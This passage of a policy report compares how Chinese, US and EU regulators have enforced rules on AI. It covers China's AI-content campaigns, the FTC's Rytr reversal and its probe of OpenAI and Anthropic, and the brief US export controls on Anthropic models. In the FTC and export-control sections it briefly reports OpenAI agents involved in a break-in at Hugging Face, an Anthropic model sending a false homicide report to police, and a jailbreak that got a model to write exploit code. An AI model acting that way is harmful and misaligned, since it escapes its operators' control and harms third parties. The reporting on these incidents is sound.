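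The years from 2020 to 2022 fit this account well. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of the online retailer Alibaba, criticized financial regulators in a speech. Within days the authorities halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate. In April 2021 the antitrust agency fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion. That July the Cyberspace Administration ordered app stores to remove the ride-hailing service Didi just after it listed in New York, and the government banned for-profit tutoring in school subjects. Chinese technology shares lost more than $1 trillion. In March 2022 Vice Premier Liu He promised policies friendlier to markets and an early end to the "rectification" of the big platforms.

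Unlike the pollution studies, Zhang's set of cases has no comparison group, and political signals don't explain the whole crackdown. The antitrust agency had published a draft of a tougher law in January 2020, nine months before Ma's speech. Part of the crackdown also lasted, since the personal data law China adopted in 2021 and the stronger antitrust law it adopted in 2022 remained in force after the pressure eased.

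### The campaigns against misuse of AI

In April 2025, the Cyberspace Administration opened a three-month campaign against AI misuse. China Daily's *China announces nationwide campaign against AI misuse* describes a first phase aimed at illegal AI applications and missing labels on AI-made content, and a second aimed at impersonation, rumors and pornography. The targets included tools that "undress" people in photographs and services that clone a face or voice without permission, according to TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025). TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI-generated content* (2026) reports a smaller action against unlabeled content in February 2026.

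China began a four-month campaign against improper AI content on April 30, 2026. Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026) lists disinformation, harm to minors, distortions of classic literature and low-grade output that the agency calls "digital swill" among its targets. The Next Web's *China launches months-long campaign against AI misuse targeting deepfakes, fraud, and disinformation* (2026) calls the campaign an annual mechanism, which would make it a repeated campaign like the environmental inspections.

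| Reported | Scope | AI products | Posts and other items | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 12, 2025 | Shanghai only | About 2,700 | Over 820,000 | Over 1,400 |
| June 20, 2025 | National | Over 3,500 | Over 960,000 | Over 3,700 |
| February 2026 | Unlabeled AI content | Not given | Over 543,000 | 13,421 |
| July 7, 2026 | National | Over 14,000 | Over 6 million | Over 26,000 |
| September 1, 2026 | National | 2,400 apps | Over 5.6 million | 49,000 |

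It is also unclear what these figures count. Xinhua's *China has dealt with over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April* (2025) reports that regulators "addressed issues with" that many products. Jiang's *Cyberspace body handles over 3,500 violations involving AI-related products* (2025) gives the same number as a count of violations, while The Next Web reports that the authorities took the products down. If Shanghai counted the same way as national regulators, the city accounted for about three-quarters of the products and 85 percent of the posts. This is possible, since several large platforms have their headquarters there, but it would mean that the campaign did little in the rest of the country.

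The 2026 totals are also inconsistent. MLex's *China removes 14,000 illegal AI products in nationwide cleanup* (2026) gives a July count of 6 million deleted posts, while OECD's *China Cracks Down on Harmful AI-Generated Content* (2026) gives a September count of 5.6 million. A running total can't fall, so the two must count different things.

If the tallies are accurate, regulators dealt with about 70 AI products a day in the first weeks of the 2025 campaign and about 200 a day in the first weeks of the 2026 one. This is good evidence of more activity but little evidence that people came across fewer deepfakes, because the number of AI tools and AI-made posts was also growing quickly and the tallies leave out how many escaped detection. The February 2026 action also doesn't prove that violations rebounded after the 2025 campaign, because a new labeling rule took effect in September 2025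 and some of the posts removed in February would have been legal the previous summer.

The campaigns run alongside a state drive to spread AI. In August 2025 China's cabinet set a goal that new AI devices and agents should reach more than 70 percent adoption by 2027. The Cyberspace Administration's 2023 rules for generative AI give equal weight to development and security, which is a mixed mandate, and the 2025 campaign's stated purposes included the industry's "healthy and orderly development". Deleting fake celebrities and undressing tools serves both goals, since people are more willing to use AI that isn't used to cheat them. The goals conflict when a safety problem lies with a leading developer. The 2026 campaign does cover the registration and safety reviews of large models, but most of what officials have reported concerns posts, accounts and small applications, which are easier to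 find and punish. *High Wire* gives reason to expect leniency toward the leading developers until a scandal changes the signal from top leaders.

### When compliance lasts

Campaigns have had the most lasting effects where complying required one expensive step that nobody would want to reverse. Laoganma is unlikely to move its factory back, but a power plant could switch off its scrubber the day after the inspectors left. Effects also last longer when whoever remains in charge can punish the company, and when companies believe that the inspectors will return and check the same things.

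A campaign can weaken compliance if it treats companies that follow the rules as harshly as those that don't. In the late 2010s, officials in Jiangsu province repeatedly halted chemical production across whole areas to reduce air pollution, even at plants that met the standards. In 2019, a group of large chemical companies in the European Chamber of Commerce in China protested against these "sudden stop policies". A manager who expects a shutdown either way has less reason to pay for cleaner equipment.

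On this evidence, the AI campaigns should have their most durable effect on registration, which a company completes once for each service. Labels, like scrubbers, need continuing effort, because someone has to apply them to every new post. Deleting an application may also have only a brief effect, because its maker can upload it again under another name. The 2025 labeling rule may help labeling last, because it requires platforms to look for labels all year. Regulators could check whether it lasts by drawing random samples of posts before, during and after a campaign and publishing the share of AI-made posts that lack a label.

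## How has the FTC handled AI companies as White House signals changed?

The effect of political signals on enforcement is easier to isolate at the FTC than at China's Cyberspace Administration, which can rewrite its own rules when its leaders' priorities change. From 2024 to 2026, the presidency, the commission's majority and the White House's instructions about AI all changed, while the wording stayed the same in Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices.

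### What Section 5 forbids

A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. The misleading claim can be implied, and the FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead.

Unfairness has a separate three-part test. The practice must cause or be likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, consumers must have no reasonable way to avoid the injury, and the benefits to consumers or competition must not outweigh it. A company that advertises an AI translator as flawless when it makes frequent errors deceives its customers. If the company advertises honestly but leaves customers' documents where strangers can read them, it may be treating its customers unfairly.

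Officials have more room to apply their own views about a technology in unfairness cases, where they must weigh harms against benefits, than in deception cases, where they mostly compare a claim with the facts.

The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first breach of Section 5. It can obtain an order, often through a settlement, and then seek fines if the company breaks it. Withdrawing an order therefore removes the threat of those fines.

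### Operation AI Comply and Rytr

In September 2024, under President Biden, the FTC announced five cases together as Operation AI Comply. According to the law firm Reed Smith, FTC staff described three of them as familiar business opportunity scams that now claimed to use AI. A fourth was against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer". All five commissioners supported these four cases.

They split 3–2 on the fifth, against Rytr, whose AI writing assistant had more than 40 uses. One of them produced customer reviews. The FTC alleged that this tool wrote detailed, genuine-sounding reviews from very little input, and that some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of them. It made two claims:

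- The service was unfair, because its likely only use was to produce fake reviews.
- Rytr had given its customers the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive others. Under this theory, the FTC can pursue a supplier for a deception that someone else carries out.

The two Republican commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented in the Rytr case. According to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation*, Ferguson warned against "strangling a potentially revolutionary technology in its cradle", and Holyoak objected that the FTC had speculated about harm without proving it. Rytr settled, and the final order in December 2024 barred it from offering any service for writing reviews.

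### Two reasons for withdrawing the order

Trump made Ferguson chairman in January 2025. That July, in America's AI Action Plan, the White House told the FTC to review investigations begun under Biden to make sure they did not "advance theories of liability that unduly burden AI innovation". It also told the FTC to review its final orders and, where appropriate, seek to change or withdraw any that unduly burdened AI innovation. The plan was a political signal, since it did not change Section 5.

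On December 22, 2025, the FTC reopened the Rytr case and set the order aside in a 2–0 vote. Ferguson and another Republican, Mark Meador, were the only commissioners left. Trump had fired the two Democrats in March, which led to the Supreme Court case Trump v. Slaughter. Holyoak had also left.

The commissioners' first reason was that the complaint did not describe a violation. Reed Smith explains that they recognized three situations in which a supplier is liable for other people's deception: it provides sellers with deceptive marketing material, sells an inherently deceptive product, or knows (or has reason to know) that the buyer will use the product to break the law. The Rytr complaint alleged none of these. On unfairness, the commissioners found no evidence that the tool had injured consumers or was likely to, and noted that almost all tools have both legal and illegal uses.

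Their second reason, the burden on innovation, depended on the first. In its *Rytr Order*, the FTC reasoned that because the company had not violated Section 5, the 2024 order brought the public no benefit and "accordingly" burdened AI innovation, contrary to the Action Plan and an earlier executive order.

The first reason alone would have justified the result, since an order that forbids lawful conduct and protects nobody is hard to defend under any president. The commissioners also had a reasonable case, although the 2024 complaint could probably have been repaired. A subscriber who generates tens of thousands of reviews is unlikely to be describing personal experiences, so the FTC might have alleged that Rytr had reason to know about the misuse. Doubts about supplier liability weren't confined to Republicans. In December 2024, the FTC, still under a Democratic majority, dropped a "means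 and instrumentalities" provision from its rule on impersonation scams after commenters called it too broad (Mondaq's *FTC Seeks Public Comment On Whether To Update Rule On Impersonation* (2026)).

But a defective complaint doesn't fully explain why the FTC set aside the Rytr order. Companies settle without testing the complaint in court, so other orders probably rest on disputable complaints, and the FTC leaves them alone. Hogan Lovells found that in the past 25 years the agency had reopened an order without a request from the company only a handful of times, nearly always to modify it rather than set it aside. Neither the facts nor the law had changed since 2024. The Action Plan gave the FTC a reason to search old orders for problems, and Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* identifies the Rytr decision as the first FTC action to carry out the plan.

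Appointments may have mattered even more than the plan. Ferguson held the same opinion when he lost the vote in 2024 and when he won it in 2025. Still, he had chaired the agency for about six months before the plan came out, and the order remained in force until five months after it. If the FTC withdrew an order that Ferguson had supported against an AI company, and did so because the order burdened innovation, the plan would be a much likelier explanation than his legal views. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) reviewed the agency's recent AI cases and described no such withdrawal.

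The FTC continued to act against fake reviews. About half an hour after it announced the Rytr decision, it announced warning letters to 10 companies about possible violations of its rule on consumer reviews, according to Reed Smith. It also continued to consider holding suppliers responsible. In September 2026 it asked for comments on whether to regulate online platforms whose advertising tools, including tools that generate text and images, help impersonation scams reach victims. Mondaq reports that the FTC also asked what degree of knowledge or participation should make a platform liable, which is close to the question the Rytr case left open.

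### A policy statement about steered answers

Trump next asked the FTC to extend its theories of liability. His December 2025 executive order gave the agency 90 days to explain how Section 5 applies when state laws require companies to alter the truthful output of AI models. The FTC published a proposal on July 1, 2026, more than three months late, and took comments until July 31.

The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) argues that consumers reasonably expect accuracy from AI systems because companies market them as tools that try to give the best possible answer. It concludes that a company may be deceiving consumers if it secretly steers its system toward another goal, such as an ideological one, even to comply with a state law. An unintentional error by the system is not a violation in itself, as DiResta explains,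 but misrepresenting how often the system makes errors may be.

The statement singles out Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, which the state passed in 2024 to curb discrimination by automated systems and has since revised. In its announcement, the FTC (2026) accused Colorado of coercing companies into advancing "the state's ideological objectives". It argued that federal law implicitly overrides such a statute where the two conflict.

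The FTC's own account of disclosure weakens that argument. A company can avoid deceiving people by telling them clearly and conspicuously that its system pursues other goals, although fine print in the terms of service is not enough. If so, a company could obey Colorado's law, disclose that it was doing so, and still comply with Section 5. The FTC could reply that few disclosures are clear enough to change what users expect, but it would have to show this case by case. A policy statement also lacks the force of law, so a court would not have to accept the agency's view of Colorado's statute.

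Noble and Tsukayama (2026) raised a broader objection for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*. They wrote that the government may not make itself the "arbiter of truth". A company accused of steering could defend itself by arguing that its answer was correct, which would force the FTC to take a position on disputed political questions.

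The proposed statement is legally compatible with the Rytr decision, though the two seem to conflict. The commissioners demanded concrete allegations before holding Rytr liable, and about six months later they proposed to base liability on a promise of accuracy that companies may only have implied. But Rytr's case depended on what its customers might do, whereas the statement concerns what AI companies tell their own customers, and deception law has long covered implied claims. Both positions also suited the White House, and the president's order, rather than legal consistency, explains why the FTC chose to write about this kind of deception.

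### When did the investigation begin?

Neither the Action Plan nor the executive order asked for the investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies that the FTC confirmed on September 30, 2026. Reports of when it started don't agree:

| Account of the start | Source |
|---|---|
| A few weeks before September 30 | A senior FTC official, to the New York Post |
| Months before | The New York Post, as the Associated Press summarized it |
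| During the summer | CBS News |
| Earlier in the year, before the OpenAI incident | An account in Semafor |
| Early steps before OpenAI's July disclosure | A person with knowledge of the inquiry, to The New York Times |

The first account comes from ChannelNews' *La FTC ouvre une enquête sur OpenAI, Anthropic et les laboratoires d'IA*, the second from Keith, and the fourth from Capelouto and Gold's *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (2026). The Indian Express carried the New York Times story.

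Most of these accounts are consistent if staff took preliminary steps in early summer and Ferguson approved a formal investigation later. OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in on July 21, so any steps taken before then were at least ten weeks old on September 30. Most people would call that "months" rather than "a few weeks". The official who spoke of weeks may have meant the formal launch.

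The early dates are still uncertain because they come from anonymous sources and the FTC has published no record of them. The agency also looks better if it started before the scandal.

On October 14, soon after its investigation became public, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which are legally enforceable requests for evidence. Each was more than 50 pages long and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). In 2023, under Biden, the FTC had also sent OpenAI a 20-page letter about its handling of personal data and its model development.

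On October 26 the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A spokesperson said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, but named none of them (Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026)). By November 4 the agency had taken no formal action against either company and had given no dates for the testimony (Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026)).

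### Why would a hands-off administration investigate?

After the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had sent a false homicide report to the Philadelphia police in July. These incidents are the most obvious explanation for the FTC's investigation, unless reports that it began earlier are right. Even then, they probably made it more urgent, as Reuters reported. The FTC sent all its demands for documents later and asked directly about the incidents. It also asked about marketing and privacy, so the inquiry may have begun with ordinary consumer complaints about chatbots and widened.

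The investigation was also useful to the White House. In September, Trump called warnings about AI a "HOAX" and opposed new rules, but he needed an answer for people who wanted them. He wrote that the Justice Department and other law enforcement bodies "will rein things in if we have to". Ferguson had argued earlier that month that there were already plenty of laws for AI. An active investigation makes that argument more believable, so the FTC's announcement a day after the White House accord contradicted the president less than it seemed to.

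The agency tried to limit the conflict. A senior official said that the United States had to win the race for superintelligence and that nothing in the investigation should stand in the way. "We're not telling them to stop," the official added (Constantin, 2026, *FTC probe into OpenAI and Anthropic could force executives to testify*). Voters may also have influenced the agency. The midterm elections were a month away, and ChannelNews cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 73 percent of Americans thought AI companies were doing too little to prevent serious harm.

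This account better explains why the probe was publicized than why it began, since Trump made his remarks in September, after the probe had reportedly started. Gold (2026), in *FTC advancing on its AI safety probe*, noted that doubts remain about how far the FTC will go under a president who favors light regulation.

A third possibility is that Ferguson distrusts the companies that ask for regulation. In mid-September he said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions from antitrust law while supporting new rules, according to Mint (2026). Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that the companies wanted the exemptions so they could agree on limits to AI development. His suspicion has a basis in economics, since rivals that agree to produce less can harm consumers, and large companies can often bear the cost of regulation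 more easily than small ones.

Anthropic's chief executive had called for a slowdown, and Anthropic is the only company whose executives the FTC has publicly confirmed it wants to question. The FTC's demand arrived on the day Anthropic filed to go public and warned investors that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny. Curi thought the administration's focus appeared to support that warning. But OpenAI received a demand for documents on the same day, and Anthropic had incidents of its own to explain. The evidence that Anthropic was singled out would be stronger if a company with a similar record that was friendlier to the White House had received no demand.

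The FTC's reported interest in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and had examined incidents for both companies, is simpler to explain. METR's staff had studied records that investigators would want to see, so the FTC could approach it as a witness. Section 5 generally covers only organizations that operate for profit, which makes METR an unlikely defendant. Some officials may still regard it as part of the movement for stricter rules, and the FTC has not explained its interest. If examining an incident leads to a 50-page government demand, even a routine one, other evaluators may be slower to volunteer, and companies may give evaluators less access.

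Ferguson's comments suggest the legal view behind the investigation. At a Reuters event, he said that he avoided treating AI systems as people, and that nobody blames a tool for doing what someone told it to do. In the Rytr case, this reasoning protected Rytr because its customers decided how to use the tool it made. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI both made the agents and set them to work, so the same reasoning would place responsibility on OpenAI.

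### Volume, targets or legal theories?

Any count of the FTC's AI cases depends on what qualifies as one. In the "Active Listening" case, a US media conglomerate and two smaller companies claimed that their advertising service used AI to listen to conversations through people's devices. The FTC alleged that they were reselling email lists, so the case involved hardly any actual AI. FBA Machine, an alleged scheme that took more than $15 million from people who wanted to run online stores, belongs to both periods because the FTC sued in 2024 and DiResta counts the later settlement as an example of the current commission's approach. There is no official count by type, so the table gives examples rather than totals.

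| Kind of matter | Before January 2025 | Since January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Money-making schemes that claim to use AI | Three cases in Operation AI Comply, including FBA Machine | Air AI; settlement with FBA Machine |
| False claims about an AI product | DoNotPay | Workado; "Active Listening" |
| Tools that customers could misuse | Rytr | Rytr order withdrawn |
| Secretly steered answers | None | Proposed policy statement |
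| Conduct of leading AI developers | Inquiry into OpenAI | Investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and others |

These examples show that ordinary fraud cases continued under both administrations, but not whether the number of cases rose or fell. Workado sold a detector of AI-written text as suitable for many kinds of writing, although its developers had trained the model mainly on academic work. The proposed order against Air AI includes an $18 million judgment over claims about earnings and performance. Such cases require no new legal theory, and they fit the FTC's promise, when it withdrew the Rytr order, to keep pursuing companies that deceive consumers about what their AI can do.

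The FTC's legal theories changed most. It narrowed the liability of companies whose tools others might misuse, and proposed a broader reading of deception for companies that steer their systems' answers. Both changes followed written instructions from the White House, and the first also followed a change in who held the votes on the commission. The FTC's targets changed later, when it extended its investigation to the leading developers without any known instruction.

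The agency's paperwork also shows small signs of the president's influence. In October 2026, when the FTC ordered nine companies to explain how they use personal data to set prices and pay, it defined AI systems as "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred term, according to the National Law Review's *FTC Launches Personalized Pricing and Compensation 6(b) Study* (2026).

If the FTC sues over escaped agents, its decision in the Rytr case will make an unfairness claim harder. The agency would need to show that an escape caused consumers substantial injury, or was likely to, with the kind of evidence it found missing from the Rytr complaint. A break-in at another AI company during an internal test may not count as such an injury. For a deception claim, the FTC would only need to show that what a company told customers about its safeguards differed from what its staff knew, and it has already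 demanded the marketing materials.

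## What happens when AI oversight rests on directives instead of a statute?

The FTC's instructions changed between 2024 and 2026 but its statute didn't, so a company that disagreed with the agency could ask a court what the law meant. US officials who wanted to examine powerful AI models before release had no law written for that purpose. In 2026 they used a series of directives, only one of which carried legal penalties.

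| Date (2026) | Directive | Legal penalty | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 21 | Planned executive order on reviewing models | None; Trump didn't sign it | He signed another version 12 days later |
| June 2 | Executive Order 14409 | None | Officials wrote a voluntary testing framework |
| June 12 | Letter requiring export licenses for two Anthropic models | Criminal and civil | The Commerce Department eased it on June 26 and withdrew it on June 30 |
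| August 1 | Deadline for the testing framework | None | The White House finished it but didn't publish it |
| September | Request to keep new models from UK testers at first | None known | The administration had reversed it by October 11 |
| September 29 | White House accord on self-policing | None | By November, officials hadn't said how they would monitor it |

### The order Trump put off

Trump called off the May signing because he disliked "certain aspects" of the order, according to *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026). A White House team had spent months negotiating it and consulted industry executives. Mint reports that Susie Wiles, then the White House chief of staff, blamed a last-minute call from David Sacks, the venture capitalist who advised Trump on AI. The cancellation surprised and displeased Wiles and Treasury Secretary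 Scott Bessent, who feared AI-led cyberattacks on banks.

Accounts differ on how much changed before June 2. Mitchell describes the May version as broader, while Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, calls the two versions nearly identical. The government's review period did shrink from 90 days to 30, according to Mondaq's *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity*. Even if nothing else changed, a review two months shorter matters to a company racing its competitors.

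The signed order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing such a model with other trusted partners. Trump ruled out using these provisions to create a mandatory license. The order also gave nobody a right to enforce it in court, so a company that thought the NSA had misjudged its model could not sue under it.

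### Eighteen days of export controls

On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners who defend computer systems. Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company not to give either model to foreign nationals, anywhere in the world, without a license. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

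The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday and took effect at once. It covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, with which the Commerce Department can privately tell one company that it now needs a license for a particular kind of export. The department had often sent such letters to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never one this broad, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026). Lutnick cited a regulation on exports that might help the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia, and a 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology. He applied the license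 requirement to foreigners from every country, including allies.

It is doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export, because the user sends a question and gets an answer but never receives the weights, the numbers that make up the model. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department told companies that remote access to cloud software was not an export. A bill pending in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it lacked that power, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out. The department's best reply is that a foreign company can partly copy a model by asking it a huge number of questions, a practice that Anthropic itself has complained about. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the regulations don't treat potential access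 alone as a release of technology. On June 23 a legal technology company with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

#### What set it off

The letter gave no specific reason. The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, known as a jailbreak. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that eight other models, including one from China and its own small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. If so, the controls did little to keep that ability from foreign attackers.

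In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic called the directive a misunderstanding and said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Officials may still have had reason to worry about what a better jailbreak would uncover, since Mythos 5 lay beneath Fable's safeguards. A senior official told Fox Business, in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, that the company had been unwilling to address the problem and had lost the government's trust. Anthropic had let the US government and British testers probe Fable's safeguards before the launch, but this cooperation did not protect it from the directive.

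It is also unclear whose technical judgment the decision rested on. Asked in July about a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". He said the government had evaluated the risk itself and named CAISI, the department's testing center, as the place where it does such assessments (S&P Global (2026)). Transformer reported that the center seemed to have tested the model days before the decision, but that its results had little influence on the outcome, which came from a contest among the president's advisers. The center's assessment might have shown which account was more accurate, but by June 10 officials had told it to stop publishing.

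#### How it ended

On June 26 Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and agencies named in an annex, but didn't mention Fable 5. He cited "significant progress" in daily talks with the company, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The same day OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the government had approved. OpenAI had agreed to the government's request but said such a process shouldn't become the long-term default (Gold, in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*).

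Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on June 30. Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity, according to DW. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, although it interrupted harmless coding work more often. The company offered government testers earlier access to its models, staff help and a share of its computing power.

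Most of these terms go well beyond the flaw that started the dispute, and no rule required Anthropic's competitors to accept them. Outsiders couldn't tell which concession had satisfied the department. On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House had sent Lutnick 12 questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Members of Congress, 2026). They asked what criteria he would use to lift the controls, whether he had tested other companies' models against the same standard, and whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the problem first. A published rule would have answered the first two questions.

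Some observers suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic, which the Defense Department had labeled a supply chain risk in February. The request to OpenAI weakens that suspicion, though it came before OpenAI's launch, whereas Anthropic received an order after launching.

### A rulebook the public can't read

The White House finished its voluntary testing framework by the August 1 deadline. The June order classified the cyberattack benchmarks and the threshold for covered models but not the framework, which officials still kept private. One official told Axios that the administration would not share a text with everyone simply because it was unclassified (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

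Leading companies reviewed the text at the White House on August 4. People briefed on the meetings told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that it applies to closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if they have "state-of-the-art" abilities and pose a national security risk. The text doesn't clearly define either condition. Various officials would conduct the review, with no single agency in charge.

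Companies that were not invited had to rely on such leaks. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, found that developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, were unsure whether they could submit a model. Some feared that customers would prefer closed models that the government had apparently approved. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stronger federal rules, argued that a rulebook can't protect the public if only the companies know its contents. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors light regulation, also objected, calling the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

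Thierer's description is partly right. When Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler in July whether the government could compel the next company to come forward, Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the path in the June order. A developer could refuse to take part in the framework, but it would do so knowing what happened on June 12.

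### A request to keep models from the British

In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let US officials test new models before sharing them with Britain's AI Security Institute. A senior official said that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. The institute had tested Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before their releases, so the official's statement could be true only if American testers had tested both models first. Anthropic did not give the institute its next model, Mythos 5.1, saying that it was available only to some US organizations.

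Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph, reports that the administration had reversed the request by October 11. The American concern was reasonable, since a model that can break into computers is worth checking against US systems early. But the institute had been finding flaws that didn't appear in the American center's public record, so the request also kept a new model from some of its most productive testers.

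### The self-policing accord

The accord of September 29 asked each company to have internal controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee to read the auditor's findings. Trump called it "morally binding" and said about 10 people would "watch over the whole enterprise" (Associated Press). Elon Musk, who signed it, described the companies as "grading each other's homework", which he thought better than each grading only its own (Hürriyet Daily News, *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge*, 2026).

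Outside auditors could reveal a lot if they were free to publish, but under the accord they report to a committee of the company's own board. The signers wrote that it might "make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. Until then, enforcement depends on laws written for other purposes, such as the one behind the FTC's investigation.

### The testing center

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute under President Biden. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it and promised that standards would no longer limit innovators. According to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand*, its tasks included testing AI models for dangerous abilities, helping the industry write voluntary standards, and opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. This mixed mandate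 came from the department, not from Congress.

On the day of the accord, Trump told agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allowed. The center is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its budget is $10 million a year. The Associated Press puts that at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, a wider gap than Transformer estimated.

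In April 2026 the White House forced out the center's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Burns had worked at Anthropic, and some officials thought the administration's feud with the company was the reason, according to the Hindustan Times. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of the center's parent institute has been standing in since. In May, White House officials had the center delete an announcement that it would test models from Google, Microsoft and Musk's xAI. The center's public reports stopped in June, and by August members of Congress were asking why.

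Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics fear that political appointees will soften findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to Trump could bring the center more attention and perhaps more money.

More evidence supports the first reading, because the center had already lost a director and its right to publish at the White House's request. If someone changed a finding, outsiders would have no public report to compare it with. But the interference hasn't clearly favored the industry. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, who told the center to stop publishing, wanted security officials to have more say over models, while OpenAI lobbied to preserve the center's power. The hoped-for money had not arrived by November, when the center still had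 its small budget and no permanent director.

### Did officials need to move this fast?

The administration's best defense is that the risk appeared quickly. Anthropic itself describes Mythos 5 as better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. A new regulation usually requires public notice and comment, which can take many months, but Lutnick acted three days after the release. A Commerce Department spokesman, Benno Kass, praised the government for addressing its concerns "in just two weeks". Kessler told Congress that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

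Flexibility also made mistakes easier to correct. Lutnick withdrew the export controls after 18 days, and the administration dropped the request about British testing within weeks. Congress might have taken years to repeal a bad law. But Congress had not given officials a better tool, and the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, a bill that would do so, was new that summer.

This argument justifies an emergency letter better than it justifies the testing framework, which officials had two months to write and then withheld even though it was not classified. Secrecy is easier to defend for the benchmarks, since a published threshold could help a developer train a model to score just below it. That reason doesn't apply to the procedure, such as who conducts a review or how a company can contest the result.

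Officials could also have acted quickly and openly. Mayer Brown suggests that once the department knew which technical capabilities concerned it, it could have published a control in an existing category for newly identified technologies. Every developer would then have known what might trigger a license requirement. Instead, each company had to bargain over its own case, and the outcome depended heavily on which advisers had the upper hand at the time, as the theory of vague statutes would predict. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, complained that private letters to individual companies were replacing rules that apply to everyone.

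The bureau's more public work had slowed over the same months. It had not added anyone to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008. At the same time, it was asking Congress to raise its enforcement funding from $122 million to $301 million. Representative Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement.

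## How has the EU AI Office enforced the AI Act under competing pressures?

American officials who wanted to examine powerful models in 2026 had to rely on voluntary agreements or on laws written for other purposes, while the European Commission's AI Office had the AI Act. The office gained its enforcement powers on August 2. By early December it had sent AI companies several rounds of questions, but the Commission had announced no formal investigation or fine under the rules for general-purpose models. Political caution could explain this record, but so could a small staff, the Act's exemption for research, or the normal pace of EU procedure.

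### What the Office can do

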